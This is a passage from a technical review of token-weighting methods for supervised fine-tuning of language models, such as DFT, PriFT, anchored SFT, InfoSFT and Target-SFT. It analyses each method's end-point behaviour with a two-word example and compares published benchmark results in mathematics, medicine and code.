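At temperature 1, a model's accuracy depends partly on how sharp its next-token distributions are, because sampling occasionally draws an unlikely token, and one bad token can ruin a long solution. If each of 300 tokens independently has a 1% chance of ruining the solution, about 5% of solutions avoid such an error, compared with about 74% if the chance is 0.1%. Hu and colleagues found that DFT sharpens next-token distributions quickly, so DFT could raise accuracy at temperature 1 even if the model learned no mathematics from it.

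Temperature alone can have a large effect on accuracy. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tested Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, on turning tree-structured expressions into text and back. With the model unchanged, accuracy was 35.7% under greedy decoding, 30.7% at temperature 0.4 and 13.9% at temperature 1. Accuracy under greedy decoding was therefore 2.6 times that at temperature 1, while DFT's accuracy in the main experiment by Wu and colleagues was at most 1.9 times SFT's. The tasks differ, so the comparison shows only that an effect of this size is possible.

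The speed of DFT's gains in mathematics also fits this explanation. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DFT passed SFT's best accuracy within the first 10 to 20 of about 390 updates. The learning rate was still warming up at that point, and the model had seen at most about 5,000 solutions. That is very little training for learning new mathematics, but it may be enough to make a model more confident in what it already does.

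Wu and colleagues also trained on the model's own answers. They sampled four solutions to each of 100,000 problems, kept the roughly 140,000 that were correct, and fine-tuned the same model on them. Average accuracy was 23.97% with ordinary SFT and 35.43% with DFT, compared with 32.00% for reinforcement learning with GRPO. The model could already write all of the training solutions. Removing the wrong answers could help both SFT and DFT, but DFT also concentrated the model on the most common steps in the correct ones, which probably explains much of its lead over SFT.

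Li and colleagues obtained a similar result by training on only some of the tokens. They ranked the tokens in the mathematics solutions by their probability under Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before fine-tuning, then trained on different parts of the ranking with three losses: log loss, 1 − p and log(1 − p). The last is an extreme case because its push on the demonstrated token's logit equals p, so it is strongest for tokens whose probability is already close to 1. With all three losses, training on only the least likely tokens gave poor accuracy. Training on only the most likely 10% gave the best accuracy, well above ordinary SFT on all the tokens. Li and colleagues attribute most of log loss's weakness to the least likely 10% of tokens, and conclude that such tokens are mainly noise for a strong model.

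But the result for the most likely tenth needs another explanation. Before training, the model gave demonstrated tokens an average probability of 0.80, so it probably gave those in the top tenth a probability close to 1. Such tokens contain almost no new information. Training on them can make the model more confident, and may also change its other predictions through the shared parameters.

Li, He and colleagues provide still more direct evidence, using a training objective that never rewards the demonstrated token. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with SFT and froze its weights. They then trained multipliers that could strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect of SFT in each part of the network, only to lower the entropy of the model's predictions. Average accuracy over 16 samples rose from 15.47% to 37.84%, compared with 32.81% for DFT. When they trained the same multipliers with log loss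 instead, accuracy reached only 16.17%.

A training signal that contains only the model's own confidence can therefore produce a larger gain than DFT does. Unlike a lower temperature, the multipliers can also change which token is most likely. When Li, He and colleagues limited the multipliers to values between 0 and 1 in the finished model, accuracy fell from 37.05% to 19.44%. They chose the allowed range of the multipliers by benchmark score, which may inflate the result somewhat.

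A direct test would compare SFT and DFT under greedy decoding, where making the top token more likely does not change the output. There appears to be no such published comparison for mathematics. In the closest evidence, DFT led SFT by 8 to 14 points when Wang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, but by only 1 to 6 points when Hu and colleagues used sharper sampling.

Results on code are mixed. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 75,000 programming examples and evaluated it with a test suite that normally scores one greedy answer per problem. Average accuracy rose from 63.6% to 74.7% with log loss and to 77.8% with a loss of 1 − p. Li, He and colleagues used the same training set to fine-tune three models that do not specialise in code. DFT scored 2.6 points higher than SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but 1.0 point lower on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 5.7 points lower on Qwen3-4B-Base.

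Decoding also complicates the continuum that Li and colleagues describe. They sampled at temperature 1 for mathematics but used greedy decoding for medicine and the puzzles. Mathematics was the only one of their three main domains in which 1 − p won clearly, and also the only one in which a sharper distribution could raise the score by itself. Decoding does not explain the failure of 1 − p on the puzzles, since greedy decoding gives no advantage to a model that spreads its probability more widely. But the contrast between mathematics and medicine may reflect what the models knew beforehand, as Li and colleagues argue, or the difference in temperature, or both. Testing the same mathematics models with greedy decoding would help to separate these explanations and would require no further training.

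## Can the weighting be kept without the concentration?

DFT narrows a model for two reasons. The model may never learn unlikely tokens in a training run of normal length, and nothing in the loss lowers a common token's probability once it is too high. A remedy can fix one problem without fixing the other.

The earlier source, which produces "is" 60% of the time and "equals" 40%, helps distinguish the remedies. If the model again started with the preference reversed, at (0.2, 0.8), SFT would end at (0.6, 0.4) and DFT at (1, 0).

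### More weight for unlikely tokens

The simplest repair is a minimum weight. Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting (TALR), as Wang and colleagues describe it, gives a demonstrated token with probability p the weight

max(p^(1/τ), w_min),

where τ is an adaptive temperature and w_min is the floor, which they set at 0.01. At τ = 1 this is DFT with a floor, much like the one in GOLD. By the growth equations, a token that starts at 0.001 then reaches 0.5 in about 170 units of time, compared with 506 under DFT and 4 under SFT.

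The floor also limits concentration, but only late, once the probability of "equals" has fallen below it. The word's weight then stops shrinking, and the two words balance when the probability of "equals" is two thirds of the floor. With a floor of 0.01 the model ends at (0.993, 0.007), and with a floor of 0.1 at (0.93, 0.07).

Mixing in ordinary log loss, as *MixCE* did, has a much larger effect. If log loss makes up a share η of the objective, the weight is η + (1 − η)p, which never falls below η. With equal shares, the model ends at about (0.65, 0.35), and an unlikely token takes at most twice as long to learn as under SFT.

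Zhu and colleagues tested a similar mixture, DFT's loss plus α times the SFT loss. In mathematics, accuracy fell from 27.5% at α = 0.01 to 16.8% at α = 10, although a large α brings the objective's optimum almost exactly to the data's own split. They sampled answers at temperature 1, where a sharper distribution can raise the score by itself, so this test may partly reward the concentration that the mixture removes. On medical questions, accuracy varied between 34% and 37% without a clear trend.

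TaiLr's weight, p/(γ + (1 − γ)p), still goes to zero for very unlikely tokens. The parameter γ sets how unlikely a token must be to lose most of its weight, with half the weight left at a probability of γ/(1 + γ). In the two-word example, the model ends at (0.62, 0.38) with γ = 0.1 and at (0.80, 0.20) with γ = 0.5. When γ is 2/3 or higher, the model gives "equals" zero probability, as it does under DFT.

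### Frozen weights

PriFT, the method of Wang and colleagues, keeps DFT's formula but takes the weight from a fixed copy of the starting model, p₀:

−p₀ log p.

Hu and colleagues prove that the optimum at each position is proportional to q p₀, the data probability times the starting model's probability. The products are 0.6 × 0.2 for "is" and 0.4 × 0.8 for "equals", which rescale to (0.27, 0.73). Both words keep some probability, but the model still favors "equals", which is less common in the data. More training would not correct this, because the starting model's probabilities are part of the target.

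Freezing the weights doesn't help the model learn unlikely tokens either. Under DFT, a token's weight grows as the model learns that token, but an unlikely token's frozen weight stays small throughout training. The table uses the earlier case of one demonstrated token and one rival.

| Starting probability | Time to reach 0.5, SFT | DFT | Frozen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 6.6 | 15 |
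| 0.01 | 2.8 | 54 | 279 |
| 0.001 | 4.0 | 506 | 3,950 |

Freezing removes the feedback loop, and this seems to help under several weighting rules. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions, training on only half of the tokens. They chose that half by probability or prediction entropy, computed with either the current model or the frozen one. SFT on all tokens reached 33.37%.

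| Tokens kept | Chosen by the current model | Chosen by the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely half | 27.32 | 30.59 |
| Least likely half | 33.78 | 35.68 |
| Highest-entropy half | 31.04 | 33.91 |
| Lowest-entropy half | 24.27 | 27.37 |

Using the frozen model to measure token probability gave better results in every row, by 2 to 3 points. Training on the least likely half of the tokens gave 35.68%, about as good as weighting all tokens by their frozen probability (35.81%) and 5 points better than training on the most likely half. Li and colleagues had found the opposite in mathematics, but in medical answers the unlikely tokens apparently carry much of what the model needs to learn.

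Wang and colleagues also tested whether the fixed copy could be a trained one. They trained reference models with DFT on different amounts of data, froze each one, and used it to weight the training of a fresh model on 10,000 other examples. The untrained copy worked best. A reference trained on only 2,000 examples already did substantially worse, and with enough training the references did worse than DFT's own changing weights. A possible reason, suggested by the algebra, is that DFT has already moved the reference from p₀ towards p₀ multiplied by a power of q, so the fresh model is trained towards a target that is already sharpened.

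A slow-moving average of the model's parameters did not beat the untrained copy either. A stronger model also did not always give better weights. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B supplied the weights for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average accuracy was 30.44%, compared with 31.38% when the smaller model used its own.

A second version, PriFT-mass, ranks the demonstrated token against its alternatives. It adds up the starting model's probabilities for the demonstrated token and every token that is no more likely. If the sum is at least 0.5, the demonstrated token gets full weight, and otherwise it gets none. The top-ranked token always gets full weight, however low its own probability. In the example, "is" scores only 0.2, so training uses only "equals" and the model ends at (0, 1), the reverse of DFT. Yet this version scored higher than plain PriFT on medical questions and with most of the models tested on mathematics.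 Such reversals may matter little when a benchmark checks only the final answer.

### Weights that know the answer

Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning also freezes the starting model, but shows it the correct answer c before asking how likely each demonstrated token is. The model being trained never sees c in its prompt. By Bayes' rule, the weight equals

p₀(token) × p₀(c, given the text up to and including the token) / p₀(c, given the text before it).

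A token that doubles the frozen model's chance of reaching the right answer gets twice the weight it would have under PriFT. In the example, knowing that the answer is 3 gives no reason to prefer "is" or "equals", so the model still ends at (0.27, 0.73). The method can correct the starting model's errors only where knowing the answer helps identify them.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Hu and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 42.73% for the method over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 38.68% for PriFT and 35.93% for DFT. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the method scored 47.80%, slightly below PriFT's 48.63%. A variant that trains only on tokens with above-average weight for their response reached 49.74%. The token weights still need to be frozen, since computing them from the current model, with the answer in its prompt, lowered accuracy on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 32.94% to 29.82%.

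Program code has no short final answer to reveal, so Hu and colleagues instead gave the frozen model a brief outline of the algorithm and data structures. This worked better than showing it the complete solution (59.70% against 57.70%). With the solution in its prompt, a model can simply copy the tokens, so a high probability no longer indicates that a token is useful.

### An anchor to the starting model

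Zhu and colleagues keep DFT's changing weights and add a penalty for leaving the starting model:

DFT loss + λ KL(p₀‖p).

The penalty is a forward KL with the starting model in place of the data. It grows without limit as the model's probability approaches zero for any word to which the starting model gave nonzero probability, so it helps keep probability spread out, which DFT alone does not do. The optimum at one position is λ p₀/(Λ − q), where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. With λ = 0.05, the value in the paper's main experiments, the model ends at about (0.81, 0.19).

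The anchor does not speed up the learning of unlikely tokens. When training starts, p equals p₀, so the anchor's penalty has no gradient and the model learns every token at the same rate as in DFT.

Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on medical questions and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The mathematics figures are means of the five benchmark scores and differ by up to 0.8 points from some of the averages printed in the paper.

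| Training examples | Medicine: SFT | DFT | Anchored SFT | Mathematics: SFT | DFT | Anchored SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33.37 | 29.19 | 42.03 | 16.73 | 27.37 | 28.75 |
| 30,000 | 36.02 | 33.14 | 42.01 | 19.13 | 27.66 | 27.58 |
| 100,000 | 35.71 | 38.06 | 39.98 | 19.15 | 26.84 | 30.50 |

In medicine, DFT trained on 10,000 examples scored below the starting model's 31.38% without the anchor, but more than 10 points above it with the anchor. Another table in the same paper lists DFT's score at 10,000 examples as 25.97%, so the result without the anchor is uncertain by a few points, but the anchor's effect is far larger than that. In mathematics, the anchor made little difference until the largest training set.

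The gain came from combining the KL penalty with probability weighting, not from the penalty alone. Ordinary SFT with a KL penalty reached only 30.95% in medicine at 10,000 examples, below SFT without one. The two-word example does not explain why the combination does so well.

Zhu and colleagues attribute DFT's poor medical results to drift from the starting model. They plotted the KL divergence from that model during medical training, and it rose steeply under DFT but stayed stable with the anchor. This stability is expected because the anchor penalises that divergence. The anchor also improved accuracy, which is more informative but does not prove that drift caused the poor results.

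#### Forward or reverse anchor?

They also replaced the anchor with the reverse KL divergence, KL(p‖p₀), which makes the optimum proportional to p₀ exp(q/λ). The direction of the KL matters most when the anchor is weak.

| Anchor strength λ | End point with KL(p₀‖p) | End point with KL(p‖p₀) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65, 0.35 | 0.65, 0.35 |
| 0.05 | 0.81, 0.19 | 0.93, 0.07 |
| 0.02 | 0.92, 0.08 | 0.9998, 0.0002 |

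As λ shrinks, the probability of "equals" falls roughly in proportion under the forward anchor and exponentially under the reverse one. Zhu and colleagues found that the forward anchor consistently improved results on three medical benchmarks, with the best results at λ around 0.1. They attribute the improvement to the anchor's mode-covering behaviour. The algebra supports that explanation for weak anchors, but multiple-choice accuracy does not measure coverage, and at λ = 0.1 the two directions give the same result in this example.

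#### Later tests

Anchored SFT's gain over DFT has held up better in medicine than in mathematics. Wang and colleagues trained the same LLaMA model on 100,000 medical questions, and it scored 42.40% with anchored SFT and 31.59% with DFT. On three mathematics models, anchored SFT's average accuracy matched DFT's or was up to 3.6 points lower.

*GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also reports mixed results for anchored SFT in mathematics. Averaged over six benchmarks, anchored SFT scored 43.6% on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, behind both DFT (49.7%) and SFT (46.8%). It scored higher than DFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B (58.5% to 56.8%) but lower on DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct (36.7% to 40.8%).

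At least one company, Writer, has used the method at large scale. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (Du, Kamble and colleagues, 2026) describes how Writer applied it to GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion parameters, to teach tool use from a small set of synthetic examples. The team chose λ = 0.1 and a very low learning rate after twelve trial runs with SFT and anchored SFT. Their anchor, r − 1 − log r with r = p₀/p, uses only the demonstrated token's probability under the two models. Its average over the model's own samples would be the reverse KL, but its average over demonstrated tokens is not exactly either direction. The report's charts compare the finished model with Writer's previous default and with rival models, so they do not isolate the anchor's contribution.

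### Weights that peak in the middle

DFT's weight is highest for tokens the model already predicts almost perfectly. *InfoSFT* moves the peak with the weight

p · max(0, log(0.93/0.07) − log(p/(1 − p))).

The weight is largest when p is about 0.57 and zero when p is 0.93 or higher. This changes where training ends. As "is" becomes more likely, the bracket shrinks for "is" and grows for "equals", so the two words balance at probabilities of 0.63 and 0.37, close to their frequencies in the data. The balance point doesn't depend on the starting model. *InfoSFT* shows that the weight is approximately DFT's plus an entropy correction, which fits this result.

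The table gives accuracy in per cent under greedy decoding, averaged over three seeds. MATH500 and AMC are sets of competition problems.

| Model and benchmark | Before fine-tuning | SFT | DFT | InfoSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH500 | 33.2 | 61.6 | 59.2 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AMC | 34.9 | 31.3 | 30.1 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 52.8 | 53.4 | 65.4 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AMC | 39.8 | 39.9 | 34.1 | 43.4 |
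| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 3.2 | 24.0 | 15.5 | 27.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AMC | 0.9 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 13.2 |

Contrary to the earlier statement about sampling temperature, there is a published comparison of SFT and DFT under greedy decoding in mathematics. SFT scored higher in five of the six rows, but DFT led by 12 points in the other. *InfoSFT* concludes from these results that DFT does well at higher temperatures largely because sampling noise disturbs it less. Resistance to sampling noise cannot explain InfoSFT's own lead under greedy decoding, which involves no sampling.

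The weight still vanishes for very unlikely tokens, which can prevent a model from learning a new format. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 70,000 examples written by DeepSeek-R1, in a new format that places a marked reasoning trace before the answer. After two epochs, accuracy on AMC was 52.4% with SFT, 47.5% with InfoSFT and 38.1% with DFT, compared with 43.7% before training. The model did not learn the format with either weighted method, because the markers that open and close the reasoning were too unlikely at first. One epoch of SFT followed by one of InfoSFT gave the best score on AIME, 20.8%, slightly above the 20.0% from two epochs of SFT.

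TrimSFT, the method in *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?*, looks at the logit gap Δ between the demonstrated token and its strongest rival. The weight is a bell curve,

exp(−(Δ − m)² / 2τ²), with m = 1.5 and τ = 0.8,

so it favours tokens that lead their rivals by a modest margin. This sounds similar to InfoSFT but behaves very differently in the example. The starting model puts "equals" ahead by 1.4, almost at the peak of the curve, while "is" trails by 1.4 and gets a weight of about 0.0015. Training therefore moves towards "equals", although "is" is more common in the data, and slows to a near standstill once the gap reaches about 4. Like the loss with α = 10, TrimSFT can make an initial preference permanent.

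This did not hurt TrimSFT's benchmark scores. It averaged 31.77% over five mathematics benchmarks on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with 29.30% for DFT and 15.47% for SFT, and it beat DFT on five of six models. On MATH500, with m = 1 and τ = 1, the full curve scored 62.80%. A one-sided version that restored full weight to tokens above the margin scored 65.98%, while one that restored it to tokens below the margin scored 28.75%. Most of the benefit on these data therefore came from suppressing unlikely tokens, as it does with DFT.

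### Somewhere else for the probability to go

When DFT gives a demonstrated token little weight, it offers no alternative: the rest of its target is the model's current distribution. Xie and colleagues fill that gap with a teacher model T. With p as the demonstrated token's probability, the target in their Target-SFT is

p · (one-hot target) + (1 − p) · r, where r(v) ∝ p(v)^(1−η) T(v)^η.

The setting η ranges from 0, where the teacher has no influence and the method is DFT, to 1, where the teacher has full influence. Suppose a drug name has a probability of 0.01 under the student and 0.99 under the teacher. At η = 1, the push on its logit is 0.98, about a hundred times DFT's. If the token is also unlikely under the teacher, the push stays small. The teacher's probability therefore helps distinguish missing knowledge from an odd choice of words, which the student's probability alone cannot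 do.

The end point also depends on the teacher. At η = 1, a teacher that matches the data leads to (0.69, 0.31), while a teacher that shares the starting model's backward preference leads to (0.27, 0.73), the same result as frozen weights.

Xie and colleagues mostly used the instruction-tuned version of each model as its teacher. The table shows average accuracy over 16 samples. Distillation here means training on a fixed mixture of the teacher's distribution and the one-hot target.

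| Model and data | SFT | Loss weighted by p | Distillation | Target-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 16.72 | 32.94 | 30.83 | 38.05 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reasoning traces | 40.55 | 32.20 | 47.36 | 49.50 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, medical reasoning | 47.41 | 38.60 | 41.86 | 47.73 |

Target-SFT had the highest average in all ten settings tested, including those where DFT scored more than 8 points below SFT. Part of its advantage over SFT and DFT comes from the teacher's extra training, so distillation is the fairer comparison.

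Wang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about teachers. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B to weight the demonstrated tokens for the 1.5B model, then gradually added a loss for matching the teacher's probabilities on all other tokens. Average accuracy dropped from 30.44% to 11.80%, below the student's score before training. But their teacher had no instruction tuning and averaged only about 21%, and with the added loss at full strength, the demonstrated token no longer had a special role. The teacher's quality could explain the disagreement, and testing one formula with both kinds of teacher would show whether it does.

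GEM combines reverse KL with an extra entropy term. An objective of the form KL(p‖q) − β H(p) has its optimum at

p(v) ∝ q(v)^(1/(1+β)),

which for β = 1 is (0.55, 0.45), more even than the data. This makes GEM an alternative to probability weighting more than a repair of it. It also fits the finding of Chen and colleagues that GEM's answers were more varied than those of SFT or DFT.

### Costs and assumptions

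A demonstrated token with probability 0.001 might be a typing error, a matter of style, or a fact the model hasn't learned. Each method amounts to a guess about which it is.

| Method | Weight on a token at 0.001 | What could raise it | Extra requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFT with a floor of 0.01 | 0.01 | Nothing until p passes 0.01 | None |
| Half DFT, half log loss | 0.5 | Already high | None |
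| PriFT | 0.001 | Nothing, as the weight is fixed | One pass of the starting model over the data |
| Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning | 0.001, adjusted for the answer | The answer makes the token more likely | The same pass, with known answers |
| Anchored SFT | 0.001 | The token becomes more likely | The starting model's predictions during training |
| InfoSFT | 0.0095 | The token becomes more likely | None |
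| TrimSFT | Almost 0 if one rival has the rest | The token closes the gap | None |
| Target-SFT | 0.001, plus the teacher's push | The teacher finds the token likely | A teacher's predictions |

PriFT's extra pass adds about a third to the computation of a one-epoch run and a sixth for two epochs. Since the pass yields one number per token, developers can store the results instead of keeping a second model in memory. Anchored SFT needs the starting model's whole distribution at every position. For LLaMA-2-7B, Zhu and colleagues measured 24% more training time than SFT and an increase in memory from 39 to 88 gigabytes. A version with LoRA needed only 41 gigabytes, because switching off the added matrices recovers the starting model. Its medical accuracy was 39.45%, compared with 42.03% for the full version. Xie and colleagues limited storage by keeping only the teacher's 64 most likely tokens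 at each position.

### Tested against each other

Two teams have each compared several of these methods on equal terms. For mathematics, Wang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and Hu and colleagues at 0.7. Both used greedy decoding for code. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Wang: Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Wang: medicine, LLaMA-2-7B | Wang: code, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Hu: Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hu: code, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B |
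|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.95 | 31.38 | 51.83 | 33.72 | 52.08 |
| SFT | 23.54 | 33.52 | 43.86 | 33.86 | 49.03 |
| DFT | 35.89 | 31.59 | 42.19 | 35.93 | |
| TALR | 36.70 | 35.73 | 43.73 | 31.82 | 59.00 |
| Anchored SFT | 35.90 | 42.40 | 47.60 | 36.49 | 53.92 |
| PriFT | 39.65 | 38.11 | 55.25 | 38.68 | 57.95 |
| PriFT-mass | 40.67 | 42.03 | 55.15 | | |
| Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning | | | | 42.73 | 59.70 |

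Frozen weights beat DFT in every column that includes both. The code tests used greedy decoding, so sharper sampling can't be the cause there. But the advantage reversed when Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeekMath-7B on mathematics, where DFT's average accuracy was 0.5 to 2.6 points higher than that of either version of PriFT. Freezing is still the best-supported change to DFT so far, even though the algebra implies that it preserves the starting model's errors. The other rankings are less stable. TALR fell below SFT in one mathematics test but came close to the top in a code test, and anchored SFT stands out only in medicine.

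The papers that introduced InfoSFT, TrimSFT and Target-SFT compare them with SFT and DFT, but not with one another or with frozen weights. It is therefore unknown whether a weight that peaks at mid-range probabilities would beat a frozen one on the same model and data. Each method also did best or nearly best in its own paper's comparison, which is common when authors tune their own method more carefully than its rivals.
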